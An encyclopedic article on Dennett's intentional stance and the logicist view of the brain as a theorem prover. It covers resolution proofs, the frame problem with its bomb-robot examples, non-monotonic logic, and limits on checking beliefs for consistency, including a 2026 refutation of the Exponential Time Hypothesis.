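# Dennett's intentional stance and the picture of the brain as a theorem prover

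## The image of the brain as a theorem prover, and the ideas behind it

The brain as a theorem prover in an overcoat is an image, attributed to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), of one way a mind might work. A theorem prover is a computer program that derives conclusions from stored sentences by formal rules of inference. In the image, such a program sits at the centre and does the thinking, while the overcoat consists of the sensors and effectors that connect it to the world. Sensors, such as eyes and ears, supply new sentences about the surroundings, and effectors, such as muscles, turn conclusions into movement. An engineer could replace the eyes with cameras and the legs with wheels without changing the program.

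The printed source of the image is uncertain. It does not appear in Dennett's *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (1988) or *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), though he describes theorem-proving programs at some length in both. Dennett did not hold this view of the brain himself, and described it mostly to argue against it as an account of mechanism.

The logicists did hold something like this view. They were artificial intelligence researchers who thought that the best way to build intelligence was logical inference over explicitly stated knowledge. In Dennett's description, a logicist's agent keeps everything it knows in one logically sound language, and each fact serves as an axiom, a starting point for proofs. An "inference engine" uses these axioms to eventually deduce what the agent should do. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence",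 had proposed a program along these lines in *Programs with Common Sense* in 1958. It would draw immediate conclusions from a list of premises, but its purpose went beyond proving theorems in pure logic. Furbach (2022) explains that McCarthy put the handling of knowledge at the centre. For McCarthy, a program would have common sense if it deduced for itself enough of the immediate consequences of what it already knew and of what anyone told it.

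Dennett is better known for the intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by assuming that it acts rationally on the beliefs and desires it ought to have. The stance is easy to confuse with the theorem-prover picture because both involve reasoning from beliefs and desires to an action. In the stance, however, the person making the prediction does the reasoning. Suppose a passenger sees a red light and expects the driver to brake, since the driver can see the light and does not want a crash. The theorem-prover picture adds the claim that the driver's brain went through the same steps as the passenger's reasoning, which the passenger's good prediction does not establish.

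### One chess computer, three predictions

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained the stance with the example of a person playing chess against a computer. The person can try to guess the computer's next move in three ways.

The first is the physical stance, which predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. The player would trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits to the type that, on a machine of that period, printed the reply on paper. This would work in principle, though Dennett called it "a pointless and herculean labor". The physical stance is more useful when something breaks. For example, someone who knows no chess can predict that an unplugged computer will not move.

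A player who takes the design stance predicts the machine's moves from what its makers built it to do. Anyone who knows the program can follow its instructions by hand and arrive at the same move. The parts may be large, such as a strategy generator, or as small as a single transistor. It does not matter what they are made of, as long as each does its job.

By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. A player could still take the intentional stance, which means working out the best move from the rules, the position and the aim of winning, and expecting the computer to make it. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett describes the procedure as listing the legal moves, usually several dozen, ranking them from wisest to most self-defeating, and predicting that the computer will choose the top one. A player who cannot tell which move is best can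 almost always eliminate all but four or five. When only one move avoids disaster, the player can predict it with near certainty without examining the wiring or the program.

Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the machine will not malfunction, and someone who takes the intentional stance also assumes that it is well designed, so a flaw in the program can defeat a reasonable prediction. The choice of stance is practical. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it. One can also take the intentional stance toward an alarm clock and say that it wants to wake its owner at seven, but this adds nothing to what the buttons and display already show.

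Animals are a more serious case. Dennett imagines a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Almost anyone will predict that the mouse goes for the cheese, without knowing anything about mouse brains or how this mouse was trained. They predict this by assuming that the mouse believes the cat is to the left and the cheese is to the right, and that it wants to eat and to avoid the cat.

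It also rests on a little logic. Dennett argued that anyone who attributes beliefs to the mouse must also attribute to it the beliefs that follow from them. If a mouse believed there was a cat to the left and wanted to avoid cats, but drew no consequence from the two, it might do anything, and attributing the belief and the desire to it would not help the observer predict its behavior. This argument restricts the observer's calculation, so it does not require the mouse to run through proofs. Dennett found something bizarre in the idea of a mouse thinking through a list of tautologies.

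In *Comments on Brainstorms* (1981), a set of notes on one of Dennett's books, McCarthy objected that there was no need to ascribe perfect rationality to a chess program as long as its behaviour was predictable. This seems right, since a program that takes every undefended pawn, wisely or not, is easy to predict from its beliefs and its one crude desire. Dennett had already conceded part of the point in 1971, when he wrote that people start by assuming a system is highly rational and lower their estimate as its performance reveals flaws.

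### Some terms for talking about minds

Philosophers call states such as believing and wanting propositional attitudes. A report of a propositional attitude has three parts: the believer, the attitude, and a proposition, which in English usually follows the word "that". In "Brutus believes that Caesar is standing on his left", Brutus is the believer, belief is the attitude, and the proposition is that Caesar is standing on Brutus's left.

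The choice of words in the that-clause can matter a great deal. Dennett borrows the example of Brutus from an article by David Israel, John Perry and Syun Tutiya. Brutus wants to kill Caesar and sees a man to his left. The man is Caesar, but if Brutus takes him for Cassius, he will leave the knife where it is. To predict what Brutus will do, an observer has to know who the man is and how Brutus identifies him. Sentences mark such differences very well, which is one reason people come to suppose that there must be sentences inside the believer.

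The philosopher Paul Churchland offered another account of the sentence's role by comparing propositions to the numbers we use to measure things. Just as a stone can weigh 144 grams without containing a numeral, a person can have a belief that we identify by a sentence without having that sentence in their brain. Dennett thought propositions were less fixed than this comparison suggests, and compared them to prices instead. A goat has a value to its owner, but there is no fixed and permanent currency in which to state it.

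A second distinction is between what is true of the whole person (the personal level) and what is true of the parts and processes inside (the sub-personal level). A hiker sees a cliff edge, feels afraid and stops. Cells in the hiker's retina respond to light and muscle fibres contract, but no cell is afraid of the cliff. Much of cognitive science consists of getting from one kind of description to the other. In *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, Dennett (1989) describes a method he had championed, which is to divide a capable system into a committee of less capable ones, and to keep dividing until the remaining jobs are very simple. On the theorem-prover picture, the working parts found this way will include sentences of the kind we use to describe the whole person.

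A system's competence is what it can do, described in the abstract, and its process is the series of steps by which it does it. In *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, an essay about a humanoid robot, Dennett (1995) wrote out what a theorem prover for understanding other people might contain. The robot believes that some candy is in a box, and that another person wants the candy and thinks it is in a jar. The program derives that the person will look in the jar. The conclusion is correct, and the lines leading to it are a fair summary of what any competent observer can work out. But they need not correspond to anything that happens in the observer, and Dennett considered such structures wrong as models of process. The example is curious because the program would itself be using a theorem prover to take the intentional stance.

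A related distinction is between following a rule and merely fitting one. Planets move in ways that fit the rules astronomers use to calculate their orbits, but they do no calculating themselves. Dennett pointed out that many cases fall between a planet and a clerk with a rulebook. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics because natural selection eliminated the wings that did not, even though those principles are not written down anywhere in the bird. A rule of good thinking might be present in a brain in the same way.

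### From a precipice to a halt

Dennett illustrated the logicist programme with an agent approaching a cliff. Perception supplies an urgent new premise, that the edge of the cliff is fast approaching. The inference engine then retrieves stored facts about cliffs, gravity and damage, how undesirable the damage would be, and the likely effects of braking or carrying on. It deduces from these that the agent should halt, and the agent halts.

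Dennett gave no formulas, but it is not hard to supply some. The method here is resolution, a rule of inference that the logician J. A. Robinson published in 1965 and that, according to Dennett, inspired early work on planning in artificial intelligence. A program that uses resolution first puts everything it knows into clauses. A clause is a list of statements of which at least one is true. The sign ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not". The sentence "if A, then B" becomes ¬A ∨ B, since either A is false or B is true. Five clauses are enough for the cliff:

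| | Clause | In words |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Approaching(edge) | The edge of a precipice is fast approaching. |
| P2 | ¬Approaching(edge) ∨ Fall(continue) | If the edge is approaching, continuing leads to a fall. |
| P3 | ¬Fall(a) ∨ Damage(a) | Any act that leads to a fall leads to damage. |
| P4 | ¬Damage(a) ∨ RuledOut(a) | Any act that leads to damage is ruled out. |
| P5 | ¬RuledOut(continue) ∨ CalledFor(halt) | If continuing is ruled out, halting is called for. |

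P1 comes from the senses, and the other four come from memory. The letter *a* stands for any act, and the program may replace it with a particular one. P4 is a desire in the form of a sentence.

The rule takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other containing its negation, removes that pair, and joins whatever remains into a new clause. If the original clauses are both true, the new one must be too. This is because if the removed statement is true, something else in the clause containing its negation must be true, and if it is false, something else in the other clause must be true.

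A resolution program usually works by refutation. It assumes the opposite of what it hopes to prove and looks for a contradiction:

1. ¬CalledFor(halt). This is the assumption: halting is not called for.
2. ¬RuledOut(continue), from line 1 and P5.
3. ¬Damage(continue), from line 2 and P4, with *continue* in place of *a*.
4. ¬Fall(continue), from line 3 and P3, again with *continue* in place of *a*.
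5. ¬Approaching(edge), from line 4 and P2.
6. The empty clause, from line 5 and P1. Nothing remains after the pair is struck out.

An empty clause is a list of alternatives with nothing on it, so it cannot be true. The assumption therefore contradicts the five premises, and anyone who accepts the premises has to accept CalledFor(halt). In ordinary language, the argument runs backwards from the decision. If there were no call to halt, it would be all right to continue, so continuing would do no damage, so there would be no fall, so there would be no edge ahead, but there is one.

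McCarthy saw a philosophical advantage in treating desires as P4 does. In his *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), he favoured a design in which sentences express all of a robot's goals and policies, and what the robot should do follows from them. An observer could then find the robot's reasons by reading its premises.

The proof, however, only produces another sentence, and a sentence does not apply a brake. McCarthy made this point in objecting to "walking encyclopedia", Dennett's term for a logicist's agent. He replied that an encyclopedia containing only knowledge would not even walk. The agent also needs a mechanism that reasons from the stored sentences to what it should do and then does it.

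The resolution rule is not among the five premises either, and adding it would not help. Lewis Carroll showed why in 1895, in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts some premises but declines to draw the conclusion until Achilles has written down, as a further premise, that the conclusion follows. It then asks for another premise to license using that one, and so on forever. McCarthy thought Achilles should have replied that the way he is built causes him to use a rule, whatever justifications there are for using it. This is an important admission from a logicist, because it means that even a pure theorem prover combines two kinds of representation. Its premises are explicit, stored as separate items that the program can read, while its skill at inference is tacit, built into the way the system works.

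The derivation also starts with its five premises already selected. A real agent would have to find them in time among everything else it knew. This difficulty, part of what Dennett called the frame problem, gave the logicists a great deal of trouble.

### Five claims in one image

The picture of the theorem prover in its overcoat combines four claims, and people often assume a fifth along with them:

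1. An observer can predict behaviour from rational beliefs and desires.
2. The brain stores beliefs as sentence-like items.
3. Thinking is deduction over those items.
4. The body and the senses only deliver premises and carry out conclusions.
5. The thought that we can put into words is the reasoning itself.

Claim 1 concerns what an observer can do, and it is compatible with almost any machinery. Chess programs are the clearest evidence. As Dennett notes, there are hundreds of them with very different designs, and an observer can predict them all by expecting the best move. So being able to predict a system from its beliefs and desires is weak evidence that it stores sentences or proves theorems. Proving theorems also doesn't guarantee that a system can be predicted this way. A robot could run flawless proofs from badly muddled premises, and nobody could predict it by assuming that its beliefs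 were sensible.

Claim 2 is about how the brain stores beliefs. In its crudest form, it would require a separate inscription for everything a person believes, including, in one of Dennett's examples, that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives on contact. Dennett remarks that nobody holds such a view. A sensible defender of claim 2 will say that the brain stores some sentence-like items explicitly and generates the rest when it needs them. The best-known theory of this kind is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thinking operates on inner representations with sentence-like structure. The alternative is that much of what we know is tacit. For example, the bent metal strip in a thermostat carries information about the room's temperature and controls the heating accordingly, though it would be odd to call the strip a sentence.

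Claim 3 depends on claim 2, because deduction needs something to work on, but not the reverse. McCarthy observed that most programs of 1985 resembled STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, in storing facts as logical formulas or in a form one could interpret as formulas. But their procedures for producing new facts from old ones were not simply drawing logical conclusions. Judged as logic, they were often wrong, because they could derive false conclusions from true premises and miss conclusions that did follow. When the programs worked, it was because their builders had debugged the particular collection of facts in them. A brain might likewise store many sentences and be rather poor at logic.

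Claim 4 is the overcoat, and Dennett shows its appeal with the example of steering a ship. Ropes or chains between the wheel and the rudder have to carry the helmsman's effort, but if a motor turns the rudder, a thin wire that carries only a signal is enough. The signal could also travel by radio or glass fibre, and the owner could replace the whole control system without touching the rudder. Nervous systems are like this up to a point. When a tumour destroys the auditory nerve, surgeons can restore hearing by replacing the nerve with a tiny cable.

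Dennett nevertheless thought the comparison misleading. Chemicals carry signals between nerve cells, and some of them change how neighbouring cells behave, so there are sensors and effectors of a sort nearly everywhere in the system and the coat has no clear edge. He also argued that the body takes part in choosing. Nausea or vertigo at the mere thought of an act is a fair sign that the act is a bad idea. One of his examples is the visual cliff, a sheet of strong glass over a visible drop. Infants who have learned to crawl hesitate to cross the glass when their mothers beckon from the other side, though they may never have fallen. Dennett took this aversion to be innate; the developmental psychologist Joseph Campos and others have traced it instead to experience of crawling. On either account, the infant stops at the edge as the agent in the derivation does, but fear seems to have replaced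 premises P2 to P4.

A logicist could reply that fear may itself be a premise, delivered by a sensor that points inwards, much as a computer can have a sensor that registers its own temperature. The disagreement is then about how separable the theorem prover is from its sensors. If the inward-pointing sensors are few and their signals are brief, the overcoat is a reasonable simplification. If there is one at nearly every junction, it becomes hard to identify a theorem prover distinct from the overcoat.

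Introspection makes claim 5 plausible. People sometimes reason in words, slowly and step by step, for instance when they wonder how to get a piano upstairs. They seldom notice themselves doing this when they make a midnight sandwich, though that also requires a lot of knowledge about bread, plates and refrigerators. Dennett's explanation is that we have conscious access only to the "upper surface" of our information-processing. This weakens claim 5 but not claim 3, because deduction might go on unconsciously. Some researchers who built deductive planners hoped that it did, and others did not care whether people thought this way as long as a robot could.

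Claim 5 might still be true of part of our mental life. Dennett separates beliefs, which animals also have, from what he calls opinions, which are bets on the truth of sentences in a language one understands. A monkey can believe that a lion is near, but only a speaker can consider the sentence "There is a lion behind that rock" and judge it true. If the distinction is sound, a theory of stored sentences and inferences between them could fit opinions well and still be quite wrong about the older kind of belief that underlies them.

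## The case for thinking as logical proof, and where it ran into trouble

In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described the Logic Theory Machine, a program that could find proofs in symbolic logic. They gave it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic, and tested it on the theorems of the book's second chapter. It proved 38 of the first 52, and one of its proofs was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's.

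One of the easier theorems is (p → ¬p) → ¬p, where the arrow means "implies". In words, a statement that implies its own denial is false. The program had an axiom, (A ∨ A) → A, in which it could replace A with any expression. Replacing A with ¬p gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. *Principia* uses "p → q" as an abbreviation for "¬p ∨ q", so the program could rewrite ¬p ∨ ¬p as p → ¬p, which completed the proof.

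For harder theorems, the program worked backwards. It looked for an axiom or earlier theorem from which the target would follow, then tried to prove whatever was still missing. Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw compared blind search to putting monkeys at typewriters in the hope of reproducing the books in the British Museum. Their program could not try everything, so it relied on heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing promising steps, and it could miss a proof that existed.

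The Logic Theory Machine rearranged formulas to do work that had seemed to need a trained mind, which makes it the natural starting point for the logicists' case. But the rules of logic only determine which steps are allowed, and something else has to choose among them. For a chapter of *Principia*, a few heuristics were enough to make that choice.

### Common sense as a list of axioms

McCarthy proposed applying the same method to everyday matters. His 1958 example was a person sitting at a desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program's premises include the locations of the desk, the car and the airport, and general rules, such as that one can walk between any two places in the home and that someone in a car can drive between any two places in the county. The program should deduce that walking to the car and then driving will get the person to the airport, and that the person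 should therefore start walking.

When McCarthy presented the paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that the conclusion did not follow, since a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller might do better to cancel the flight. He was right about the logic. The premises show at most that the plan would work if nothing interfered. The program can conclude "I should do it" only if it also assumes that there is no obstacle and no better plan. The logicists spent much of the next thirty years looking for a good way to state that assumption.

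They thought it worth the trouble partly because sentences are reusable. The sentence "the car is at home" helps with planning a trip to the airport, but also with finding an umbrella left on the back seat or answering a neighbour who wants to borrow the car. A routine for driving to the airport might have the car's location built into it, but in a form that can't be used to find the umbrella.

Knowledge stored as sentences is also easy to correct. In his *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy distinguished between a designer who improves a robot's design and a person who gives the robot a relevant fact. The designer has to understand the machinery, while the informant needs to understand little about it. People usually correct each other by supplying facts. Someone who hears that the bridge is closed takes another road, and the person who told them did not need to know how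 the brain works.

McCarthy drew on one of Dennett's own stories, in which a man called Tom is drugged in a Shakey's pizza parlour in Costa Mesa and wakes in a very similar Shakey's in Westwood. Tom makes many mistakes about where things are, but gets his bearings as soon as someone tells him about the move. A single fact seems to correct a large number of beliefs. McCarthy held that a robot's language should be designed so that a recovery like Tom's changes as few stored sentences as possible. If Tom's knowledge were instead a large set of separate habits, it would be much less clear how one remark could correct them all.

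McCarthy thought resolution was the only rule of inference that had to be built into a machine. All its other rules could then be sentences in its memory, open to inspection and change.

A separate disagreement with Dennett was about what a theory of belief is for. Dennett's account ties having beliefs closely to being predictable, but McCarthy thought a science should do more than predict. An astronomer might predict the paths of the planets perfectly and indefinitely without knowing that energy and momentum are conserved. Similarly, we want to be able to state that nothing we could say would convince a certain person that 2 + 2 = 5. This is a claim about every possible remark, including those nobody will ever make, and a list of successful predictions does not contain it.

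McCarthy also thought that such predictions hold only under certain conditions, as they do in engineering. The maker of a flip-flop, an electronic part that stores a single bit, guarantees its behaviour only if the voltages and signal timing stay within certain limits. In McCarthy's view, a person's beliefs likewise let us predict what they will do only if they start in a proper state and receive proper inputs. A drugged man who wakes up in the wrong pizza parlour does not meet these conditions, so it is no surprise that we find it hard to decide what his beliefs refer to.

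These are good arguments for stating a theory of belief in a precise language with words like "every" and "no". They are weaker as arguments about the brain, because the general statement about the stubborn person is the theorist's description of that person, and it could be true of someone whose brain contains no sentences.

The programme had also produced little that worked. McCarthy admitted in 1985 that nobody had built a program that reasoned from its goals and knowledge to what it should do, and that the difficulties were poorly understood. Fischer Black had written the earliest planner to use logic, but it did not lead to a general reasoner. McCarthy suggested first building a "Missouri program", named after the "Show Me State", that would only check an argument, found by another program, that the robot should do something. He did not think even this would be easy.

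The systems that did work were brittle. A program that had drawn only true conclusions might begin to draw false ones when someone added another truth to its memory. This undermines one of the best arguments for using sentences, because anyone who tells the machine something true has to worry, as its designer would, about how the statement will affect it.

The most determined attempt to supply enough knowledge was CYC, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. His team wrote out common sense by hand in a single formal language so that an inference engine could deduce further facts from it. Dennett's examples of such facts were that people prefer not to have their feet cut off and that sunbathers are rare on Cape Cod in February. Estimates in 1988 put the work at person-centuries. Dennett expected little from the project but added that one could not be certain without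 building it. CYC eventually held many millions of statements, and Lenat's team came to rely on more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules because a general theorem prover was too slow.

### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett opened *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about robots that also have too much to think about. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the room and the key, and sees that the battery is on a wagon. It plans PULLOUT(Wagon, Room, t), which means pulling the wagon out of the room at time t, and does so before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but has not concluded that the bomb will come out with the battery.

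The designers decide that their next robot must deduce the side effects of its plans. They call it R1D1, for "robot-deducer", and put it in the same situation. It also considers pulling out the wagon, and starts deducing what would follow. The bomb explodes when R1D1 has just proved that the colour of the walls will not change and is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon.

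So the designers build R2D1, the "robot-relevant-deducer", which labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room and does nothing. When they shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications. It adds each one to a list as soon as it finds it irrelevant, and it is still doing this when the bomb goes off again.

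Dennett called the difficulty behind all three failures the frame problem. He took the name from McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who had used it in 1969 for a narrower problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* defines the narrow version as the problem of describing the effects of actions in logic without also writing a large number of formulas about everything the actions don't change.

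Suppose that a robot moves a blue block onto a table. An axiom about moving tells it that the block is now on the table. To conclude that the block is still blue, it needs another axiom:

*If x is blue, and I move x onto y, then x is blue afterwards.*

McCarthy and Hayes called axioms of this kind frame axioms. The robot needs a similar one for every other action, such as picking the block up or giving it to someone, and another full set for each of the block's other properties, such as its weight and shape. With 100 kinds of action and 500 properties, there are 50,000 pairs, and nearly all of them need an axiom stating that the action leaves the property unchanged. A general rule that blue things stay blue would not work, because the robot may be able to paint them.

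The planning program STRIPS avoided the frame axioms by assuming that an action changes only what its definition lists. This works well unless an action has consequences that nobody listed. Dennett's example is a person who carries a turkey sandwich on a plate from the kitchen to an armchair. If the definition of carrying mentions only the plate, the program will conclude that the sandwich is still in the kitchen. R1 made the same mistake about the bomb. The programmer can add a rule about things on plates, but will then have to handle cases where the sandwich falls off or someone has glued the plate to the table.

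### Repairs to the logic

Bar-Hillel's taxi and the glued plate raise the same kind of difficulty, which McCarthy illustrated with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that seats two, and if the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the missionaries will be eaten. Someone might propose walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge. Told that there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter. When he hears the solution, he objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it. Nothing in the puzzle rules out these possibilities, and no one could list all such possibilities in advance.

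Ordinary logic cannot deal with this person because it is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Everyday reasoning is non-monotonic. We conclude that the party can cross in the boat, then withdraw that conclusion when we hear that there are no oars. Around 1980 several researchers developed logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn in this way.

McCarthy's version was circumscription. The program has a rule that a boat will carry people across unless there is something abnormal about it:

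*Boat(x) and not Abnormal(x) → Crosses(x)*

Given only that b is a boat, we cannot derive in ordinary logic that b will cross, because b might be abnormal. With circumscription, the program considers only those situations in which as few things are abnormal as the premises allow. Here nothing has to be abnormal, so b is normal and will cross. If we add the premises that b has no oars and that a boat without oars is abnormal, then b is abnormal in every situation that fits the premises, and the program no longer concludes that b will cross.

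In *Comments on Dennett's "Beyond Belief"* (1980), McCarthy suggested that the same idea might explain Tom's confusion about the pizza parlours. A reasoner could conclude that a name refers to the same thing each time it appears, unless there is reason to think otherwise. Tom follows this policy when he uses the name "Shakey's", and he goes wrong only because of his unusual journey. Once he learns of the journey, he needs two names instead of one.

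Frame axioms look like an ideal use for circumscription. One rule could state that facts persist through an action unless something is abnormal, and the program could then assume as few abnormalities as possible. In 1985 McCarthy agreed with the computer scientist Drew McDermott that non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved the narrow frame problem. The next year McDermott and Steve Hanks published an example showing that the problem was harder than he and McCarthy had thought.

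In their example, someone loads a gun, waits a moment, and fires it at a man called Fred. Fred should die. His death is an abnormality, because people who are alive normally stay alive. But suppose the gun somehow unloads itself during the wait. That is also an abnormality, because loaded guns normally stay loaded, but Fred then survives, which is normal. Each version contains one abnormality that the other doesn't, so neither has fewer in the sense that circumscription requires. The program can conclude only that one of the two happened.

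Researchers found several ways to fix this. Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991 was to write one axiom for each property, listing everything that can change it:

*The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action loads it, or it was loaded before and the action neither fires nor unloads it.*

Waiting is not on the list, so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. The robot with 500 properties now needs about 500 of these axioms instead of nearly 50,000. This solves the narrow problem, at least when the programmer can list the causes of each change. It also allows a rule that whatever is on the wagon moves with it, so R1 could have derived that the bomb would move too.

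### The problem of relevance

None of this would have saved R1D1, which had no difficulty deriving true conclusions about the wagon. Dennett made the point by giving R1D1 perfect knowledge of the probabilities. It believes that the wheels will make an audible noise with probability 0.7864, that there will be no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and that the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. It still has to pick out the belief about the bomb from all the others in time to act on it. Dennett therefore denied that the frame problem was just the old philosophical problem of how to learn from experience, since a robot could have learned everything it needed and still fail to use it.

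Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in 1981 that logical systems were especially badly suited to handling relevance, because adding an axiom can only permit more conclusions. If a programmer adds axioms about what is relevant, the system will still produce all the conclusions it produced before, along with annoying statements about their irrelevance. R2D1 behaves this way. The usual reply is that a theorem prover also has a control procedure that selects which inferences to try, and the programmer can improve that procedure without changing the axioms. The Logic Theory Machine had used such a procedure from the start.

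Dennett's R2D1 example is also a little unfair to the robot's designers, since a robot can ignore a fact without doing any work, just as a librarian can leave a book unread without taking it off the shelf. If the robot files its facts under suitable headings, thinking about the wagon can bring up the objects on it without bringing up the colour of the walls.

The filing system runs into trouble because what matters depends on the situation. The noise of the wagon's wheels is irrelevant to most trips, but it matters a great deal if a guard dog is asleep in the next room. Someone who works out the headings in advance has to anticipate the dog, and a robot that works them out as it goes along first needs to recognise what is relevant. Dennett described a similar difficulty with the axioms. The logicists wanted few of them, for the sake of generality, but then the system would waste time rederiving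 the same useful facts whenever it saw a cliff.

Giving up deduction does not remove the problem. Minsky and Roger Schank stored knowledge as stereotypes of familiar situations, which Minsky called frames and Schank called scripts. A program with a restaurant script assumes there will be a menu and a bill, and registers when either is missing. Dennett thought such programs handled ordinary cases and their expected variations well, but when something odd happened they behaved like insects, repeating a routine that no longer made sense, until a programmer repaired it.

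People handle the problem better, but not perfectly. Dennett mentions the familiar experience of planning how to move a piano and then getting stuck at an obstacle that anyone could have foreseen. He suggests that we get by with rather sloppy planning, memories of other people's blunders, and frequent checks as we go. This makes the engineer's task easier, because a robot only has to find most of what matters most of the time.

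The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed one way a brain might manage it, which Conscious Entities' *global workspace beats frame problem* (2010) discusses. They described many specialised processes working at the same time, rather than a single reasoner searching through everything it knows. These processes compete for access to a shared "workspace", and the winner's information goes out to all the others. No single process has to examine the whole store of knowledge, but each has to detect when it has something to contribute, and the competition has to favour the right one. This is more promising than R2D1's list, though it leaves much of the problem unsolved.

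Dennett also questioned whether the new logics had anything to do with people. He called a design a "cognitive wheel" if it was elegant but thoroughly unbiological, since evolution has produced almost no animals with wheels. He suspected that circumscription was one. It reproduces the familiar fact that people jump to sensible conclusions, but he found it hard to believe that its detailed procedures resembled anything in the brain. He also offered McCarthy the defence that formal work of this kind can clarify what any reasoner has to accomplish, whatever its parts are like. This seems sound, but it supports circumscription as an account of competence and does not show that the process of thinking is deduction.

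### The cost of being consistent

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak made a more mathematical objection, also based on time, in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). Suppose a person wants to check whether their beliefs are consistent, meaning that they could all be true together. The textbook method is a truth table, which has one line for each combination of true and false among the simple statements. One statement needs two lines, two need four, and n need 2ⁿ.

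Most people have far more than 138 beliefs, but the truth table for even 138 independent statements has 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak imagined a computer that could check each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, about 6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. It would need roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ seconds to finish, or about sixty billion years, more than four times the age of the universe.

A truth table is close to the slowest way to check whether the 138 beliefs can all be true. If they were all simple, unrelated statements, nobody would need a table to see that they could. The problem becomes difficult only when the beliefs are compounds, such as "either the butler or the cook is lying", that share parts and restrict one another. Many sets of compounds are easy too. In the precipice derivation, for instance, no clause contains more than one unnegated statement, and a computer can check such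 sets very quickly. Modern programs for the general task, known as SAT solvers, often handle engineering problems with many thousands of variables, because they use each dead end to rule out other combinations.

A better version of the argument is about the worst case. Checking whether compound statements are consistent is known in computer science as the satisfiability problem, or SAT. It belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P contains the problems that a computer can also solve quickly. SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all the others, and P would equal NP.

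Until the autumn of 2026, many researchers believed a stronger claim, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the version of the problem in which each clause has three parts. According to the hypothesis, there is some constant c greater than zero such that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of statements. If this were true, doubling the number of statements would square that minimum number of steps.

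The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that its AI had found, with a version that a computer had checked, and Anthropic released its own. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving aside some smaller factors, OpenAI's method takes a number of steps that grows like 2 to the power of

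*n × (log log n) / √(log n)*

times a constant. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any constant c that a defender of the hypothesis might choose.

The fraction shrinks extremely slowly, however. Using base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant, it is about 1.06 for 138 statements, which is no improvement on the truth table, and still 0.97 for a million. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the details of the algorithm that it simply tries every combination unless there are at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Cherniak's imaginary computer would therefore gain nothing from the algorithm.

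The result also does not speed up the solution of other hard problems in NP. Fortnow points out that the best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n cities, still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. Translating such a problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the speedup disappears.

Whether P equals NP is still open. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, treated it as unsettled on 28 November. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved a related statement, VP ≠ VNP, which is a counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Researchers had regarded it as a "warmup" for the main problem since the 1970s. The result does not settle how hard it is to check beliefs for consistency, and any argument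 about the mind that assumes P ≠ NP still relies on a conjecture.

An older result does not depend on any conjecture. McCarthy's axioms are in first-order logic, which adds words like "every" and "some" to the logic of truth tables. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. A theorem prover can be designed to eventually find a proof if one exists. If none exists, it may search forever, and there is no general way to know that it should stop.

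This also matters for the non-monotonic logics. Reiter's default logic lets a program conclude that a boat is usable if that conclusion is consistent with the rest of its information. To be sure the rule applies, the program must first prove this consistency. In first-order logic, no procedure can do so in every case where it holds, even with unlimited time. A rule meant for drawing conclusions from incomplete information therefore depends on a check that might never end, and in practice programmers have to settle for a limited search or a simpler language.

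Undecidability does not rule out the brain being a theorem prover. A program can use a restricted language in which it can compute the answer to every question, or it can stop searching after a tenth of a second. McCarthy had asked only that the program deduce the immediate consequences of its knowledge. A network of nerve cells that guaranteed perfect consistency would face the same difficulty, because the difficulty comes from the task, whether or not the machine stores sentences.

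The argument does hold against the ideal of perfect rationality. No agent with limited time can be sure of believing everything that follows from its beliefs, or of holding no beliefs that conflict. Anyone who predicts behaviour by assuming perfect rationality should therefore expect to be wrong now and then. A deductive agent also needs a policy for choosing which inferences to try and when to stop, which R1D1 lacked.

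### Robots without a central reasoner

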